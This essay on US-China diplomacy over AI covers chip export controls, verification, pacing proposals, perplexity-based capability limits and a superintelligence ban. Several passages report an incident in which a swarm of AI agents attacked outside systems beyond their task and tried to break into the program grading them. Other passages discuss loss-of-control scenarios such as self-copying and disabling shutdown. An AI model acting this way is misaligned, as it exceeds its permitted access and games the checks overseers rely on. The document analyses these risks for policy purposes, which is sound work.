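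To check that both sides were obeying, inspectors would also have to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what the largest groups of them were doing. Export controls already produce some of this information. Licence applications name buyers and quantities, and the November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China to identify their end users. The rule also adds together the capacity of data centres that work as a single system, which any limit on training would have to do as well. A Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after their sale.

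These records cover only one side. A limit binding both countries would require the same information about data centres in the United States, which American companies would be reluctant to share with Beijing. China would have to open its own data centres to inspection and report the chips made by Huawei and other Chinese companies, which American licences don't cover.

Strict export controls can make it harder to count China's AI chips. Smuggled chips are not reliably recorded, whereas a licensed sale records the buyer and the quantity. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia also have more reason to buy from Huawei. The policy that best preserves the American lead may therefore leave Washington knowing less about China's computing power.

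Distillation would also weaken the count, because a company that can train a strong model partly on another model's answers needs fewer chips to reach a given ability. Negotiators who set a limit on computing power would have to lower it over time or add rules on copying.

### Whether to trade chips for safety

The best argument for keeping chips out of safety talks is that a chip sale is hard to reverse. If Washington let a Chinese company buy 100,000 advanced chips in exchange for a promise to test models carefully, the company could use the chips for years even if the promise lapsed within a week. Foreigners might not notice the lapse.

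Linking chip controls to safety cooperation would also make the two governments bargain over measures that both should want anyway. Each benefits from learning that a runaway model has entered its hospitals' systems. If Beijing could get chips by agreeing to such warnings, it would have a reason to withhold cooperation that it might otherwise have given freely. The United States could likewise withhold its own safety measures. Every dispute over a chip licence would then threaten the channel for reporting incidents. Singer also opposes trading chips for safety promises.

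One argument for including chips in the talks is that Beijing raises the controls whatever the agenda. Its AI safety framework lists them as a danger to the AI supply chain. If American officials refuse to discuss the controls, they give up the chance to ask for anything in return. They may also have less to offer later, because Chinese companies are already ordering few H200s and the controls will lose much of their value as a bargaining tool if Chinese chips become good enough. Bessent thinks that is "probably many years" away. If he is right, Washington has time to wait, but the risk from frontier models may need to be addressed sooner.

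Talks that exclude chips can't produce a verifiable limit on frontier models, though they can produce warnings, shared testing methods and statements of principle. Officials who want only those results should keep chips out, because including them would add risk and bring little benefit. Those who want limits will have to discuss chips eventually, and the argument about reversibility should then shape the terms. Washington could offer licences in return for verifiable access, such as reports on where each chip is and inspections of the largest data centres. It could release the chips in small batches and halt shipments if the reports stopped. American data centres would have to accept comparable checks, or Beijing would have little reason to agree.

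Such a trade would be difficult in Washington. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for advanced chips bound for China. Moolenaar said that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether a president could deliver the chips he promised.

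## The argument over putting superintelligence on the leaders' agenda

Trump and Xi have talked about misuse, guardrails and human control. Neither government has published anything showing that the two leaders have discussed superintelligence in the research sense of AI far more capable than people. Some American commentators and people in the AI industry think they should, or should at least discuss losing control of the models that come before it. Others think a presidential discussion would achieve little, or would help one country at the other's expense.

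### Who asks for it, and what they want

Thomas Friedman, the New York Times columnist who met Wang Yi in October, made the broadest request. In Oman Observer's *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), a reprint of his column, he urged both presidents to put off tariffs and Taiwan and meet at once about artificial general intelligence and the "super intelligent" machines he expected to follow. He wanted rules and built-in controls to stop rogue actors from using such systems and the systems from going rogue themselves, and he compared this to Soviet-American nuclear arms control. He also argued that once AI was in every car, watch and toaster, two countries that did not trust each other's AI would have little left to trade except soybeans.

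By May 2026 his request was narrower. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), he asked Trump and Xi to start working together on AI-enabled cyberattacks, along with seven companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. The reasoning came from Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. He argued that the United States and China don't shut down each other's electricity grids because each could do the same in return, but that this deterrence does not work on a small criminal group with the same tools, because it has no grid to lose.

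Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, asked for a conversation limited to extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. Officials could compare how they organize red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. They would not share specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data. He thought a grand bargain to end the AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable.

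In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) asked for a structured dialogue on loss of control. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, after a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing.

The Center for American Progress had the most detailed list. Before the September summit it proposed five results:

1. A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns.
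2. A narrow joint definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, one serious enough to justify slowing development.
3. A working group on how to slow development, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that both countries would publish their latest research on keeping AI models under control.
5. A statement by Trump and Xi about the risks of misalignment and loss of control.

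The two governments soon agreed to something like the first, and to a dialogue that includes part of the third. They did not define a threat, promise to publish research or issue the statement.

Most of these requests concern models that exist now or will exist soon. That may be good tactics, since a president can understand a hacked bank more easily than a hypothetical machine. But Zhao (2026), in *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI*, objected to such an agenda because chip controls, distillation and keeping models away from terrorists all concern who gets to use a tool. An agreement on those questions will not help much if AI stops being a tool that people control, and Zhao wanted the presidents to discuss that possibility directly.

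### Why presidents

A limit on frontier models would affect more departments than any one minister controls. In Washington, the Commerce Department licenses chips, the Pentagon develops autonomous weapons, and the Treasury leads the AI talks. Bessent cannot offer restraint by the Pentagon in return for a concession from He Lifeng, and his side has excluded chips from the dialogue. Trump and Xi could bargain across all these subjects. Their ability to do so matters a great deal for a limit but hardly at all for what Singer wants, because engineers can compare tests without either side making concessions. Presidential involvement could even make a small technical exchange harder by tying it to a dispute over tariffs.

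Presidents can also make it safe for other people to talk. Before the Beijing summit, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum in Washington with American and Chinese AI researchers. Bessent criticized Sanders on X for asking foreigners to advise Americans on AI rules, according to *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a New York Times report reprinted by News Times. By September Bessent was himself discussing AI incidents with a Chinese vice premier. The most obvious change in between was that Trump had approved the talks.

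Researchers have felt the same pressure. The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, said this year that they would refuse papers from institutions under American sanctions, including several major Chinese ones. They reversed the decision, but many Chinese scholars said they still would not take part. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thinks the most useful thing the presidents could do is signal that cooperation on AI is politically acceptable. He told the New York Times that they did not need a comprehensive, binding pact.

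They have now given that signal for AI in general, but probably not for superintelligence. A Chinese official can talk about loss of control because Xi has used the phrase, but Xi has said nothing in public about whether companies should stop short of some level of AI capability. An American official who raised the question would be going further than the president, who promised in Shenzhen to block robust regulation.

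The last argument is about time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about this summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside targets. The attacks were unrelated to the agents' task, and the agents also tried to break into the program that graded their work. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

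According to Zhao, Amodei expects AI to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks within a year or two, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it only a few years later. Diplomacy has been much slower. After Woodside, officials needed six months to hold one meeting in Geneva and more than a year to agree on the Lima sentence, in which neither side gave up much. Talks on an actual limit that began in Miami could easily run into 2028.

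Both men run AI companies and may be wrong about the dates, but Zhao's argument does not depend on them. By the time anyone could prove that AI had become an independent actor, banks, hospitals and telephone networks might depend on it so heavily that switching it off would itself be a disaster. This is a sound argument for preparing early, but it does not show which preparations are worthwhile or that two presidents have to make them.

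### The American lead

Many Americans who worry about Chinese AI would rather concentrate on staying ahead. Feith (2026), a former official on Trump's National Security Council, told a Senate committee in June that America had to win the AI race and that export controls were important to preserving its advantages. Anthropic has described two versions of 2028 and prefers the one in which democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened controls on computing power and disrupted distillation. People who think this way fear that Trump would trade away part of the lead at a summit for a promise that Xi would not keep.

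A conversation does not by itself give up any lead, but it could leak secrets, which is part of what worries Senator Blumenthal. Singer proposes that the frontier companies help officials decide what to share, since they know best which details would help a competitor. He adds that officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind.

A more searching reply, Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), questions what the lead is for. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities the lead covers, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI became so powerful that none of those mattered, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Advocates of the lead need to answer that last question in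 particular, because a country that loses control of its own system gains nothing from having built it first.

The gap may also be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year, China Daily reported. Benchmarks probably understate the gap, because the best American models are not public and scores bunch together when tests become easy. But if the trend is roughly right, Washington will have less to offer in a negotiation next year than now.

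The objection about the lead is therefore strong against one type of agreement, a limit that stops the leader at once and lets the follower catch up. Most advocates have so far asked the presidents only to discuss the dangers, and the objection is weak against that request.

### Two suspicions of a trap

Some Americans expect Beijing to use the talks as leverage, offering reassuring words about safety in return for chips. Many Chinese experts, in turn, distrust American motives. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who has taken part in many discussions with American scholars, told the New York Times that Chinese colleagues were sceptical, especially those in security and defence. They saw Trump's loosening of AI rules at home as proof that American talk of safety was a trap to slow China down. Jiang said they believed China should never trust an American proposal for AI cooperation on behalf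 of all humankind. He himself supports continued engagement.

Trump has since expanded the testing of new models, which weakens the sceptics' evidence, but his speech in Shenzhen against robust regulation added to it.

The two sides also suspect each other over superintelligence itself. According to the New York Times report, many American scholars and officials believe that China is secretly racing towards it. Chinese scholars insist that China is not focused on it, and Beijing talks mostly about practical uses of AI. If the Chinese scholars are right, a ban would require China to give up little now, but Beijing could reasonably say that the problem is American and that American companies should stop first. If the scholars are wrong, Beijing has a reason to keep the subject off the agenda.

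The Center for American Progress replies that talks require self-interest rather than trust. It thinks the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a rogue AI, and is probably more afraid of an American company rushing out a new model under investor pressure than of Chinese companies, which the party believes it can manage. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, but it fits the post in which CCTV attacked Anthropic and demanded outside audits. If the guess is right, Beijing would want to know how Washington supervises American companies, whatever happens with chips.

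Kelly and colleagues make a similar point when they call common cause on these risks a strategic choice and "not a concession".

Self-interest is enough to justify some measures. Each government benefits from a warning about a runaway model, and from any research that makes the other's models easier to control. The Center for American Progress argues that Washington might publish such research even if China published none, because safer Chinese open-weight models would benefit everyone who uses them. A limit on capability would require either trust or inspections, because each government does best by breaking the limit while the other obeys it.

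### No way to check

Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", but warns that verifying compliance will be difficult. James Lewis thinks it is too early for arms control, though neither man's position is an argument against talks.

Verification methods also take time to develop. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, point out that American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and data exchanges for missiles. Similar work on AI could begin before either president had decided whether to accept a limit. The two governments would then have methods to build on in a later crisis or, if the work failed, would at least know that a limit was impossible to check.

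One method is already being tried. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can see how it trains models as well as test the finished ones. An international version would be much harder, because Beijing is unlikely to let an American evaluator work in DeepSeek's offices and OpenAI would not welcome a Chinese one. Each country could instead inspect its own companies and exchange findings with the other, but a government that wanted to cheat would control the inspectors.

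### A phrase that passes for progress

A summit could also do harm by appearing to settle the matter. In Shenzhen the presidents reportedly favoured "minimum guardrails" without discussing what these were. If they endorsed "safe superintelligence" without discussing what it meant, companies could quote the phrase and continue as before, and officials could tell critics that the leaders had dealt with the issue. Trump also calls all AI "super intelligence", so he could truthfully announce an agreement on super intelligence that covered only online fraud.

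Ding would reply that vague approval still lets other people cooperate. The record partly supports him. The vague agreement in May led to the September dialogue and channel, while the equally vague one at Woodside led to a single unproductive day. The outcomes probably differed because, after the May agreement, officials had a state visit to prepare for and an incident channel to negotiate. A general phrase from the presidents is therefore more useful if it comes with a task and a date.

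### What unofficial talks have found

Scholars, former officials and company staff from both countries have discussed these questions in track-two talks for years. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit such dialogues with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva. This year Brookings published a report from its dialogue about a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, the same danger Bessent emphasized.

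The same participants wrote a glossary of AI terms. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the New York Times that they could not agree on what "loss of control" means, and that the dialogues were helpful but still at "a pretty early starting point".

The disagreement is partly about national priorities. According to the New York Times report, American scholars have generally wanted to discuss existential risks, such as AI-designed pathogens, accidental nuclear war and superintelligence. Chinese researchers and officials have more often raised social stability and state security, including misinformation and chatbots whose answers get around internet controls. There are also differences within China, where Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has found many definitions of loss of control, according to the Center for American Progress.

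The July incident shows why the wording matters. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems without anyone's permission. This was clearly a loss of control if the term means that a system acts outside its developer's instructions, but not if it means that nobody can stop the system any more, because OpenAI paused its work, strengthened its safeguards and mostly resumed. A government that had promised to report every loss of control could in good faith have either reported the incident or kept silent.

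So far, this is a reason for better preparation, and some would say for keeping the presidents out of it until experts have agreed. But the experts have been talking for seven years, and it is doubtful that more time alone will produce a definition. A definition may also be unnecessary, because officials could list specific events, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or disabling a shutdown command, and agree to treat them as serious whatever anyone calls them. China's safety framework already describes several such events, and American companies have reported actual cases.

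Track-two participants have agreed more on practical measures than on wording. They have suggested an emergency hotline for AI accidents and shared standards for testing whether a model could help make dangerous biological agents. The two governments have since adopted a version of the hotline, though not necessarily because of the scholars, but they have not adopted the testing standards. Such standards would be useful because, in an evaluation cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

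Singer reports another promising sign. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. When two laboratories that do not trust each other get similar results separately, their governments can discuss findings that neither side invented for the meeting.

Kelly and two colleagues also returned from China encouraged, concluding that there was a basis for structured dialogue. In April they presented at forums in Shanghai and Beijing and spoke privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, brought a method for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system, adapted from how intelligence agencies look for early signs of an attack. This is an American account based on conversations with hosts who had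 chosen to take part, so it gives little evidence about the security officials whose doubts Jiang described.

### What the presidents could agree

The least demanding step would be for the two countries to agree on a description of the danger. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and expanding it later. The phrase comes from the CCTV post, so Beijing could hardly refuse to discuss what it means. The centre also suggests opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident, where Chinese officials could ask questions, to make the danger concrete. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that honestly showing what Americans are seeing, and what they are doing about it, is a powerful way to influence China.

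A promise to publish research on controlling AI would require more, because some of this research also makes models more useful. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably is both a safety technique and a selling point. Companies would want to decide for themselves which research counted as safety research, and governments would have to check that companies were not keeping the best parts secret.

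The presidents could also fund tools for slowing down AI development without deciding to use them. Employees of the leading American AI companies asked for this on 28 July in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, including Amodei's, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were meant for use if slowing down ever became necessary.

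The signatories want governments involved because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The same problem exists between countries. Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not. The Center for American Progress saw a small opening in this, since his reason would no longer apply if China agreed to slow down too. His statement could equally mean that he did not expect to be asked to pause.

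Amodei has since called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes pacing development through American legislation with outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. With China, he wants coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That combination avoids trading access to chips for promises, but Xi seems unlikely to accept it without some change to the controls.

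### A number for the limit

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, went beyond general calls for pacing and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

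OpenAI suggests defining a limit by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. If the model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower score. For a text of N pieces, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece. Researchers call the quantity inside the exponential the loss.

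Under such a limit, companies would agree not to train a model with a perplexity below a certain number until they could show, for example, that people could still monitor what their models did. One advantage over counting chips is that perplexity falls if engineers find a way to train a better model on the same hardware, so the limit would account for improvements that a chip count would miss.

Kaplan (2026) gave Anthropic's reply on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures, which AI companies rarely do, and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model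 for good results in tasks such as writing code. It is also easy to game and would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how large this gap might be. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. The uncertainty is wide, from 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. If it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

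Half speed would still help, because a dangerous ability that was two years away at the current pace would be four years away under the cap. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. But the half-speed estimate comes from a period without a cap. Companies that had no other way to improve their models would surely work harder on reinforcement learning, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

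Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to AI companies, and Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The United States and China would have to negotiate each of these points. They would also have to choose a test text that was fair to models trained mainly on English and models trained mainly on Chinese. Examiners would need access to models as they were before reinforcement learning, and companies guard these versions closely. Inspectors would still have to watch the large data centres, because nobody could test a model that a government had concealed. OpenAI's earlier paper, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also has a section headed "The United States should lead", which Beijing would not accept as the basis for a joint limit.

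Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for it to slow down. A limit set at the leader's current level would also keep its rivals from overtaking it. Putting the subject on the presidents' agenda would partly answer this objection because governments, not companies, would set the terms, though they would still depend on the companies for most of the measurements.

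### A ban

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the most demanding proposal in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. Yao helps lead China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, so the proposal has a supporter close to the government, but neither man can commit the government to anything.

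A ban on superintelligence looks easier to agree on than a limit, because nobody has superintelligence to give up, but it would be hard to enforce. Trump and Xi could agree not to build it without any company having to cancel a training run the next day. However, developers cannot tell beforehand exactly which model will be superintelligent, and once one is, it may be too late to enforce anything. An effective ban would therefore have to stop companies some distance short of superintelligence, by restricting computing power, perplexity or the use of AI to do AI research. The two governments would then still have to negotiate over measurements, inspections and chips.

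They would also have to agree on when to lift it. Scientists in the two countries might reach a consensus on safety, since they read the same papers and run similar tests. Public support would be harder to compare, because American voters could express theirs in elections, while in China the Communist Party would decide whether the public was in favor.
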